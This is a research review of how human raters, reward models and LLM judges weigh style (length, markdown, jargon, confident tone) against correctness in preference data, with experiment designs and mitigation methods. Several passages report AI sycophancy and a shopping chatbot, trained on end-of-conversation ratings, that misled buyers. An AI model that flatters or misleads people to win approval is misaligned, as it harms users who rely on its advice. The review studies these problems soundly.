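*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedges helped people judge an AI's work more when they marked its actual errors. In the study, 210 participants judged whether an AI had placed puzzle pieces correctly. With generic messages, they rated its correctness at 77.6 out of 100. When the researchers used the known solution to add hedges where the AI was wrong, the rating fell to 56.1 and people became better at telling right placements from wrong ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty appeared about as often, but many were in the wrong places. They lowered the rating to 61.5 without a similar improvement in judgement.

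People can also learn how well a model's hedges predict its errors. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of the capital-cities game, with feedback after each round. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision about whether to rely on it 97% of the time. When it instead gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, participants made the right decision only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though its wording had become reliable. Raters who never find out which answers were correct can't learn this way.

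To test whether raters value justified doubt, an experiment needs both settled questions, such as the one about boiling water, and open ones, such as why a houseplant is dying. If raters penalise a hedge equally in both cases, they are ignoring whether it is justified. On the open question, the degree of confidence is part of the substance, because "It is definitely overwatering" overstates the evidence even if overwatering turns out to be the cause.

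### Different raters, different tastes

Personality may affect how people respond to a confident tone. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) asked ten British users to adjust nine features of a model's style until they got the answer they liked best. Participants who were more agreeable or more open to experience tended to prefer an authoritative style, while more neurotic participants tended to avoid it.

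Only 162 of the 600 choices were usable, and the analysis tested five personality traits as well as trust in language models. The study had ten participants, so one unusual person could produce any of these patterns. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary. They also analysed three public preference datasets and found a significant association between authoritativeness and preference in only one, where a more authoritative style went with 11.1% lower odds of being preferred.

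How much raters think they know about a subject may not predict who resists a misleading tone, even if actual knowledge helps. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear difference between participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right and those who expected to get fewer. For one model, the first group's estimates favoured the right answer over a wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the second.

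A researcher who wants to compare types of rater should recruit many raters and measure their traits before they vote. For this comparison, 100 raters who each judge 24 pairs are far more useful than ten who each judge 240, although both groups produce 2,400 votes.

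## Do people, reward models and LLM judges weigh formatting alike?

Reward models and LLM judges are used in place of human raters, so it makes sense to show all three the same pairs of answers. Otherwise, a gap between people and models could come from the answers. If raters choose the bulleted version of an answer 55% of the time, a reward model that has learned their preference should score it about 0.2 higher. A reward model that scores it 0.9 higher overweights bullets, and training on its scores will produce more bullets than the raters' votes justify.

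Most published comparisons count choices, which can be misleading. If raters choose the bulleted version in 55% of otherwise identical pairs, a reward model can match that preference exactly by adding 0.2 to the score of a bulleted answer. But it will then score the bulleted version higher in every pair, so it will be counted as choosing bullets 100% of the time. When three raters vote on each pair and the majority decides, bullets will win about 57% of the pairs, and the model will disagree with the majority on the other 43%.

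Comparing relative weights is safer. If human raters give bullets a weight of 0.2 and correctness 0.85, bullets have 24% as much weight as correctness. If a reward model's score rises by 0.9 for bullets and 1.5 for correctness, the ratio is 60%, so the model gives bullets two and a half times as much relative weight as people do. Ratios can also be compared across reward models that score on different scales. A conjoint experiment with planted errors would measure both weights, but the studies below mostly report which answer was chosen.

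### Rewriting answers for people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which tests five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote answers twice, as in RATE, to produce 100 pairs in which one version had more of the attribute than the other.

Three people judged each pair. For four of the attributes, the judges were Prolific participants who had to explain each choice in writing. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, even though they knew what the study was testing.

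The same pairs went to four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated two figures for each attribute:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

A model can have the same overall skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated, because it may make different choices on individual pairs. If people and the model each choose the flattering version half the time, they could still disagree on every pair.

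| Version with more | Reward models chose it | Human majority chose it | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |

Reward models came closest to people on structure, where miscalibration was 12.6%, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five attributes. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

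The amount of an attribute in an answer had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign seems more important because it means that, on average, the models rewarded features people slightly disliked rather than exaggerating a preference people already had.

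Some of the miscalibration comes from noise in the human votes. The last column of the table counts a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three raters voting at random would average 75%, or slightly less if some votes were ties. The actual raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. Their agreement on any given pair was therefore about what random voting would produce, and no model could reliably match their majority votes.

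Noise doesn't explain the jargon result, though. A model that always chose the plainer version would have disagreed with the majority in only about 21% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed in more than half. Choosing the jargon-heavy version at random in 47.5% of pairs would have matched the majority about as often as they did.

The raters' preference for shorter answers is also surprising, since crowd workers and experts both preferred longer ones in Wu and Aji's experiment. This may be because of how GPT-4o lengthened the answers. In one example, it turned "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress" into a sentence about "muscular fortification through resistance training" and "notable reductions in cortisol levels". The longer version adds some information but is much harder to read. The raters also had to explain each choice, which may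 have made them less tolerant of such writing than people who only click on an answer.

### What the reward models learned from

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

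A 65.5% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.64. A reward model that learned this gap would choose the structured version in nearly every otherwise identical pair, so the fact that these models chose it 89.5% of the time doesn't show that they amplified the 65.5% preference in the data.

Jargon is different. The reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time, less often than the labels in their training data did (54.4%). The larger gap is between those labels and the people in the experiment, who preferred it only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary preference data, an answer with technical terms may also come from a more capable model or contain more expertise. The rewritten pairs removed much of that association, and people then mostly preferred plain language. A reward model that treats jargon as a sign of quality may therefore fit its training data accurately but still predict people's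 preferences poorly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters notice an attribute more easily when it is isolated. It's also unclear how many of the Skywork labels reflect human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences, but the collection combines several datasets, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a later family of reward models, points out that language models label much of the preference data in circulation.

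### Two annotators and five judges

The results for structure suggest that people like formatting about as much as models do. A smaller test suggests that they don't. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers in markdown with answers in plain prose that had the same content. Two people chose between the versions in 30 pairs, with the formatting displayed as a reader would see it. Five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 assessed the same pairs:

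| | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the annotators did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The 17-point gap, for Llama, probably understates the difference, because Llama rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties and the annotators rated none that way. In the remaining pairs, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time.

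Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased, but two annotators can't establish what people in general prefer. One of the annotators was Soumik, who knew the purpose of the test. The two chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, when chance would give about 50%. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had picked the first answer every time.

Soumik gives a margin of error of about 13 points, which treats the 60 votes as independent and doesn't account for how much other people might differ from these two. A standard 95% interval for the average person, calculated from their scores of 63% and 50%, would be about 85 points either way, which covers every possible score from 0% to 100%. The test does show that the judges differed from these two people on these 30 pairs.

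The conclusion would change if Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters were the benchmark. The majority of their raters chose the more structured answer in about 90% of pairs, which corresponds to roughly 80% of individual votes. Claude's 83% would then be close to the human rate, and Llama's 73% slightly below it. The two studies used different questions and rewrites, and "more structured" can mean better organised as well as more heavily formatted. Still, it's hard to say whether a judge exaggerates human preferences when estimates of those preferences range from 57% to 80%.

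If the 57% figure is right, labeling preference data with an LLM judge instead of human annotators would greatly change how much weight a reward model gives markdown. A reward model fitted to the annotators' votes would give it a weight of about 0.3. One fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices would give it about 3.5, four times the weight of correctness in the earlier example (0.85). A judge that consistently applies a slight preference can produce nearly unanimous labels, and a reward model fitted to those labels will learn it as a strong preference.

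The judges' preference also depended on the subject. In a larger set of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose markdown for mathematics questions. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Some of this variation may reflect a sensible view of where formatting helps. Soumik doesn't break down the human votes by subject, so it's unclear whether people make the same distinction.

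Newer judges don't share a single taste either. In July 2026, Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, asked three models which of two identical answers was more faithful to a source, when the only difference was a bullet at the start of one:

| Judge | Chose the bullet, answers of 1–2 words | Chose the bullet, answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% (English), 43% (Turkish) | 81% |
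| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% (English), 2% (Turkish) | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% (English), 89% (Turkish) | 65% |

DeepSeek's preference reversed as the answers got longer, so a test on short answers alone would have misrepresented its preference on long ones. The plain version apparently always came first, so Gemini's figures could simply mean that it picks the first of two equivalent answers. No people judged these pairs.

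Ballı also describes a mistake that human raters would probably have caught. A software setting had cut one model's false Turkish answers to about two words each, and some were identical to the true answers. As a result, GLM seemed to be 32 percentage points worse at rejecting false answers in Turkish than in English, and the gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. With the setting corrected, GLM chose the true answer every time. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating results.

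### Crossing correctness with style

Rewritten pairs with the same content can measure a preference for formatting, but not how strongly a model weighs it against correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on answers that vary in both correctness and style. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer (for safety, an appropriate and an inappropriate response), and each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown.

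Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The test sorts them into three groups:

- In **easy** pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- In **normal** pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In **hard** pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and an otherwise identical answer that said "entanglement" instead of superposition 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

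The table shows how often various models preferred the right answer:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best overall in 2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In hard pairs, style favours the wrong answer. The best model of 2024 preferred the right answer in 46.6% of these pairs, so the effects of style and correctness roughly cancelled out. In mathematics, it preferred the right answer in only 28.4% of hard pairs.

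The last row's average of 96.0%, from July 2025, appears to be the highest published result. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for an LLM judge that follows detailed evaluation instructions. A strong reward model can therefore give style much less weight relative to correctness than the 2024 models did.

Progress on hard pairs depends on the training data and the model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues analysed. The model scored only 42.4% on hard pairs. An adjustment to reduce its bias raised this to 52.6% but lowered its score on easy pairs from 87.6% to 82.0%. The newer Skywork models were trained on 26 million pairs checked by people and language models, but the smallest still scored only 54.8% on hard pairs. It also scored lower on normal pairs (78.0%), so part of its difficulty was in recognising errors.

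The best evidence that a model ignores style is a small gap between its scores on hard and easy pairs, as in the last row of the table. A high score on hard pairs isn't enough, because a model that always chose the less elaborate answer would score 100% on hard pairs and 0% on easy ones. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favoured plain answers.

RM-Bench also has limits as a conjoint design. It has no short answers with markdown, so it can't show whether formatting matters more in short answers than in long ones. Its concise answers also leave out content, averaging 40 tokens on general-knowledge questions versus at least 351 for the detailed versions. So a reward model might prefer a detailed answer with one error for reasons that have little to do with style.

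People checked the answers in RM-Bench but didn't vote on its nine pairs, so it measures whether a model prefers correct answers, not whether it weighs style as people do. The best reward models may now be less swayed by style than ordinary raters. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers' ratings implied that they would choose a short correct answer over a long one with major errors only 42% of the time. Wu and Aji used different questions and errors from RM-Bench, so it would be useful to show its pairs to human raters.

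*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Arena comparisons in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. The test can show whether a reward model also scores the other answer higher in these exceptions to the general preference for length and formatting. But because it includes only exceptions, it can't show how strong that preference is.

### Seeing the same differences

Judges could disagree about which answer is better because they rate its attributes differently or because they weigh the same attributes differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. After excluding two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers, the researchers found that judges who chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For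 example, 19 judges all found one home-workout plan more specific than another, but split 11 to 8 on which was better.

Cao and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were very stable across two halves of its choices, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only about 0.61. Changing the judge can therefore change the result of an evaluation, even if both judges describe the answers in the same way.

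These weights have the same form as part-worths, but they come from existing answers rather than designed ones, so the effects of attributes that usually occur together are hard to separate. Judges also agreed less about substance than the average suggests. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 23 cases, agreeing on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of overall choices. There were too few people and cases to estimate human weights, and the researchers had chosen most of the cases because LLM judges disagreed about them.

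### Could LLM judges replace the raters?

An LLM can judge thousands of pairs in an afternoon, so a researcher might want to run the whole conjoint experiment without people. Hung and colleagues replicated published conjoint studies, comparing five language models with the original respondents across 13 experimental setups.

All five models passed a test of whether they chose each attribute level about as often as people did, but the test was so lenient that a program with no preferences could have passed too. Hung and colleagues measured the difference using the Hellinger distance, and a model passed if its distance was reliably below 0.3. If people chose long answers 60% of the time and a program chose them 50% of the time by flipping a coin, the distance would be about 0.07.

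The models did much worse on harder tests. None predicted individual respondents' choices well enough to pass. Their typical error in estimating an average marginal component effect (AMCE) often exceeded five percentage points. The median AMCE in a review of 15 well-known conjoint studies was five points, so the error was often as large as the effect a researcher would be trying to measure.

The results also depended on which model answered, and for many effects the models differed by more than sampling error. Even this performance may overstate the models' ability, because they could have seen the published results during training. Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models to keep costs down, so newer ones might do better.

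However, a more capable model could be a worse substitute for human raters of AI answers. A model that can give the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres will detect a reversed conclusion that many people miss. Its choices would then overstate how much people weigh correctness, and it might also have its own bias towards markdown. Asking it to answer like a member of the public may not help, since it would have to predict which errors that person would overlook.

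LLM judges are more promising as a supplement to human raters. Hung and colleagues suggest testing a design on simulated respondents before paying human ones. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a judge could also compare answers on each attribute, with human votes determining how much each attribute counts. When they refitted the weights to outside labels, including some human preferences, average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a separate test on three datasets, most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A conjoint experiment doesn't need a judge to assess correctness, because the researcher already knows which answers contain the planted errors.

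## When is a taste for length or formatting an error, and what should be done with the data?

A part-worth measures how much an attribute affects raters' judgments, but it doesn't show whether the attribute should affect them. Length could get a weight of 0.2 because the extra words made the explanation easier to follow, or only because they made it look as if more work had gone into it.

The weight raters give to length or formatting can be called an error only against a standard of quality that doesn't come from their votes. Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature includes such a standard (R, the true quality of an answer), but it works with any choice of R. R could be whether the answer is true, which answer the same raters would choose if they knew the facts, or how well people do when they use the answer.

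### Comparing ratings with the truth

Forecasting tournaments are useful here because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants estimated the probability of political and economic events and explained their reasoning. Other forecasters rated each explanation's usefulness on a five-point scale, without seeing the accompanying probability.

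The researchers had GPT-4o score 5,190 explanations for 50 patterns of reasoning, then added the word count (as a square root). They used the same 51 features in two regressions, one predicting the ratings and the other predicting the accuracy of the forecasts. These features show the contrast most clearly:

| Feature | Weight in ratings | Weight in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | the largest, positive | small, negative |
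| Reliance on facts | fairly large, positive | little |
| Extreme confidence | close to zero | the largest, negative |

Raters recognised good reasoning to some extent, since the patterns that went with accurate forecasts tended to get higher ratings. But they misjudged how much each pattern mattered relative to the others, and their weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with the weights for predicting accuracy. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for a score built from GPT-4o's pattern scores.

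Nobody randomised the explanations' length, so the large weight on word count could partly reflect good reasoning that GPT-4o missed. But longer explanations should then have gone with better forecasts, and they didn't. A more serious problem is that raters were asked to score how well an explanation used a checklist of good forecasting habits. A long explanation has room for more of the checklist, so raters may have scored the explanations fairly, and their ratings are a mistake only if someone uses them to decide which forecast to believe.

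The result also depends on the data. In a newer set of 42,809 explanations, raters judged how much each one helped them update their own forecasts. Their ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the GPT-4o score did (correlations of 0.19 and 0.16). When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over many explanations by the same forecaster, the GPT-4o score did better in both datasets, although the difference in the older one could be due to chance.

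A researcher could do the same with preference data by fact-checking a few hundred answers and fitting one regression to the votes and another to correctness. Suppose long answers turn out to be correct 70% of the time and short ones 50%. When exactly one answer in a long–short pair is correct, it will be the long one 70% of the time. A rater who can't check the physics would then have good reason to choose the long answer.

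However, favoring longer answers can be reasonable for raters and still be harmful in a reward model that learns to do the same. Training on the reward model's scores can make wrong answers longer too, so that length is no longer a sign of correctness.

### What would raters choose if they knew the facts?

Checking accuracy can't show which of two correct answers is better, or how much correctness should count against other qualities. Another approach is to tell raters the facts and see whether their choice changes.

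Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment of this kind in May 2026. They planned to recruit 800 American adults, who would each answer 30 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they would see an AI's answer, which might agree or disagree with their own and might be right or wrong, and rate it from zero to five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating, and half afterwards.

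The AI's explanations use ten standard templates, so their wording has no systematic relation to whether the AI is correct or agrees with the participant. The AI agrees with some participants' wrong answers 45% of the time and with others' 25% of the time, while its accuracy stays almost the same. Some participants get English and mathematics questions, and others get questions about social groups on which many Americans hold false beliefs.

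The most informative comparison is between wrong answers that agree with the participant and wrong answers that don't. If people prefer the agreeing ones only before they know the truth, the preference comes from a mistaken belief, but if they still prefer them afterwards, they like agreement even when they know the answer is wrong. The planned sample could detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations among people who already know the truth, and the smallest effect in a pilot was 0.62. The experiment was due to end on 31 May, but no results appear to be public.

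Ordinary ratings of sycophantic models conflict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people rated a more sycophantic model 0.07 points lower than the baseline for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The baseline may already have been about as sycophantic as people like. These ratings don't show whether people would approve of an answer they knew to be wrong.

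Knowing the outcome made a large difference in a shopping experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They had 200 people ask a chatbot about products whose features only the chatbot could see. Participants rated it once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. One chatbot's training used feedback from the end of each conversation, and the other's used feedback from after a simulated purchase:

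| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same. The fall to 2.65 probably reflects some disappointment with the product as well as with the advice. The experiment shows that people can be satisfied with advice they later regret. It doesn't show that human feedback would produce the same misleading chatbot, because the feedback used in training came from a language model standing in for customers.

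Telling raters the facts before they vote would separate error from taste for length, as it would for confident wording. If the weight of length fell from 0.65 to 0.2, the drop of 0.45 would be the part that came from treating length as evidence of correctness. The remaining 0.2 would be a taste raters keep when they know the facts, which by this standard isn't an error.

### Isn't readable presentation part of quality?

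Presentation may deserve more credit than either standard gives it, because people can use a clear answer more easily. Wu and Aji, who found that crowd workers rewarded length more than correctness, point out that a detailed, complicated explanation of black holes may be accurate but useless to an eight-year-old. On this view, raters who choose the well-formatted answer are often right, and a developer who trains the preference away makes the product worse.

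Calling a taste for length or formatting an error is partly a claim about performance, which researchers can measure. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. For each question, participants saw two plans written by a language model and chose the one they thought would help more. They then worked through one of the two, assigned at random, so the researchers could compare the plans people liked with the plans that led to quick, correct answers.

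The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of mathematics questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, counting a tie as half. With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the choices may have been no better than guessing. Only about seven people tried each plan, so it is uncertain which plan was really better, and that limits how well any judge could do. But participants also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

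They preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, unlike the raters in most of the experiments described earlier, who favored length. Such plans tended to help people more on trivia questions but made no detectable difference on mathematics questions, so performance supports the preference only for trivia.

Formatting also misled people. For one mathematics question, every participant preferred a plan laid out as a neat series of calculations, although it led to a wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

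Some evidence favours the defenders of presentation. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by an AI agent, to use the 25 least helpful plans. Most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. The researchers suggest that simpler and clearer steps would help, so correctness alone doesn't make a plan useful. Presentation affects performance, but people don't seem good at predicting which presentation will help them.

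The right weight for formatting is therefore not always zero, and readers' performance can suggest a better target. In the earlier invented example, raters gave formatting 45% as much weight as correctness (0.34 compared with 0.75). Suppose a researcher tests readers after they see the answers and finds that formatting raises the share who know the right answer by 4 percentage points, while correctness raises it by 50. Formatting then helps readers 8% as much as correctness does, so raters would be right to give it some weight, but much less than they do now.

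Test scores don't measure enjoyment or reading time, though, and Balepur and colleagues warn that training only for what helps people could become paternalistic. The best standard depends on the purpose of the answer. Truth suits factual questions, performance suits instructions, and informed choice suits requests where taste matters a lot, such as a birthday poem. On a factual question, a vote for a wrong answer because of its presentation usually counts as an error under all three standards.

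### Testing a preference dataset

No published procedure appears to test a preference dataset against a conjoint experiment, but the methods described so far can be combined into one.

**The researcher should set the thresholds before collecting votes.** The largest acceptable weight on length depends on β, the strength of training, because training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(β × weight). Suppose the starting model writes long answers half the time, β is 5, and the developer would accept an increase to 60%. The weight must then stay below ln(1.5) / 5, or about 0.08, which corresponds to a 52% win rate for long answers.

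A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a weight is small enough, because a tiny experiment could produce one whatever the true weight. To show that, the whole confidence interval has to be within the threshold. If length has no effect, about 1,050 independent votes give an 80% chance of showing that its weight is between −0.2 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.08, the same chance would take more than 6,000 votes.

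**The next step is to estimate the weights raters give to surface features when substance is held equal.** The ten answers per question in the running example already include the necessary pairs. Each pair matches the long, plain, correct, confident answer with a shorter, formatted or hedged version that makes the same claims.

**A third set of votes should test whether presentation can reverse a correct choice.** The hardest case puts a correct answer that is short, plain and hedged against a wrong one that is long, formatted and confident. Neither is among the ten answers, so this adds two texts per question, or 48 for 24 questions. With the weights from the invented example, the difference in score is

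0.75 − 0.65 − 0.34 − 0.44 = −0.68

The correct answer would win only 34% of the votes, compared with 68% if both answers had the same presentation. Real votes are still needed, because raters who notice the mistake may reject the wrong answer however well it is presented. In *JudgmentBench*, lengthening the weaker answer was enough to change the lawyers' majority choice, but those answers contained no planted errors.

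**Finally, the researcher can compare the experimental weights with coefficients from the dataset.** Both have to describe the same change, such as going from 50 words to 100. Suppose length has a weight of 0.20 in the experiment, with a standard error of 0.07, and a coefficient of 0.45 in the dataset, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.40, so something other than chance separates them. The possible patterns have different explanations:

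| Weight in the experiment | Coefficient in the dataset | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Positive | Longer answers in the dataset are better in other ways, such as completeness |
| Positive | About the same | Raters' taste for length is enough to explain the coefficient |
| Positive | Near zero | Raters like length, but the longer answers in the dataset are worse in other ways |
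| Negative | Positive | Raters dislike the attribute itself, but it accompanies something they like |

If every coefficient in the dataset is, say, 60% of the matching weight in the experiment, careless voting is a simpler explanation than four separate differences in substance.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured how strongly each of five attributes correlated with human choices between rewritten answers, and with the labels on 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. The two correlations were similar for length, vagueness and sycophancy. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation was much higher for structure and lower for jargon. Jargon fits the last row of the table, because the training labels favoured it and people mostly rejected it. The two sets of pairs had different questions and raters, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

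To reduce this uncertainty, researchers should draw the experiment's questions from the dataset, keeping the same proportions of factual, practical and creative requests. The experiment's raters should also vote on several hundred of the dataset's original pairs. If their votes produce roughly the same coefficients as the original labels, differences between raters are unlikely to explain a gap between the experiment and the dataset. If the coefficients differ, the experiment's results describe its own raters better than the people who labelled the data.

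The results apply only to answers of similar length, with similar errors and a similar mix of right and wrong. An analyst can adjust for a different mix after fact-checking a sample of the dataset.

The damage from a reversal depends on how common such pairs are in the dataset. If the wrong answer has every advantage of presentation in 3% of pairs, a fall in the correct answer's win rate from 68% to 34% adds about one wrong label per 100 pairs. This count understates the problem, because the reward model learns something about length from every pair in which one answer is longer.

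### Would separate scores help?

When the dataset's coefficient for length reflects completeness, it may be best to leave the votes unadjusted, since style control would also remove some of the effect of completeness. When the coefficient reflects the raters' own taste for length, and that taste fails the chosen standard, a developer has several options.

One is to stop asking for a single overall judgement. Wu and Aji repeated their experiment with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Two versions of the answers show what happened. The first two columns give ratings from the original overall question, and the last two give ratings for accuracy alone:

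| Version | Crowd, overall | GPT-4, overall | Crowd, accuracy | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 970 | 1096 | 963 | 1158 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1206 | 1036 | 993 |

GPT-4 preferred the long answer with errors to the short correct one overall, but rated the short correct answer 165 points higher when it judged accuracy alone. Crowd workers rated the long answer higher both times, by 62 points overall and 73 points for accuracy. They also rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 and 963).

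GPT-4 could apparently recognise many of the errors but gave them too little weight in its overall judgement, and asking it about accuracy separately fixed that. Most crowd workers seem to have missed the errors, and a separate question about accuracy doesn't help them find any. Separate scores are therefore more promising for judges who can check the facts, such as specialists or capable LLM judges. A developer then has to decide how much each score counts, which at least makes the choice explicit.

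### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Another option is to change what the reward model learns. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They added the new pairs to the training data with the original labels, so the reward model could learn that adding jargon doesn't turn a rejected answer into the preferred one.

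Average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the average conceals large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The original reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and chose sycophantic ones less often. The new pairs pushed them further in the same direction. This isn't surprising, because the attribute appeared only in the losing answer of each new pair, which teaches a model to penalise the attribute rather than ignore it. The small changes are also uncertain, because people judged few pairs and agreed little about length and sycophancy.

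A conjoint experiment could provide a better target. If raters choose bullets 55% of the time when the claims are the same, the new data could include pairs that differ only in bullets, with the bulleted version winning 55% of them. Setting that rate to 50% could instead teach indifference to bullets. This adaptation is untested.

The choice of target matters more than the method. Lower miscalibration means that a reward model matches people's choices more often, so if people choose the wrong answer because it is longer, a perfectly calibrated model will also score that answer higher.

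### Treating bias as a nuisance term

Developers who use LLM judges can also estimate the judges' bias and separate it from human preferences. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model the two kinds of vote together:

P(a person chooses A) = σ(X·θ)

P(the judge chooses A) = σ(X·θ + W·a)

X describes the differences between the two answers, and θ contains the weights people give them. W describes the differences that the judge weighs differently from people, and a measures by how much. W·a is a nuisance term, meaning the analyst estimates it only to remove it. If people give bullets a weight of 0.2 and the judge gives them 0.9, then θ is 0.2 and a is 0.7.

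The judge's votes on pairs that differ only in bullets reveal the total, 0.9, but not how to divide it. Some comparisons that seem informative about human preferences may therefore reveal very little. With one human weight and one bias to estimate, the useful information is

I = A − C² / D

A is the information the comparisons would give about the human weight if the bias were already known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Suppose one set of comparisons has A = 100, D = 100 and C = 90. Only 19 units of useful information remain. A second set with A = 70, D = 100 and C = 20 has 66, so it is much better, although it looks worse on A alone.

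Du and colleagues choose comparisons by the information that remains after accounting for overlap, giving priority to the weights that most affect the trained model's behaviour. They tested this on 49,635 archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 LLM judges. They measured regret as the loss from training on the estimated weights instead of reference weights fitted to a separate set of human votes. Regret was 29.1% lower than with an otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap.

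The practical gain was small. The new method correctly predicted 58.27% of human choices, compared with 58.21% for a simpler but otherwise identical method and 58.22% for choosing comparisons at random. It also needs an accurate description of the judge's bias, which the researchers learned from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge votes. In simulations with too little earlier data, errors in that description made the new method perform worse than the simpler one.

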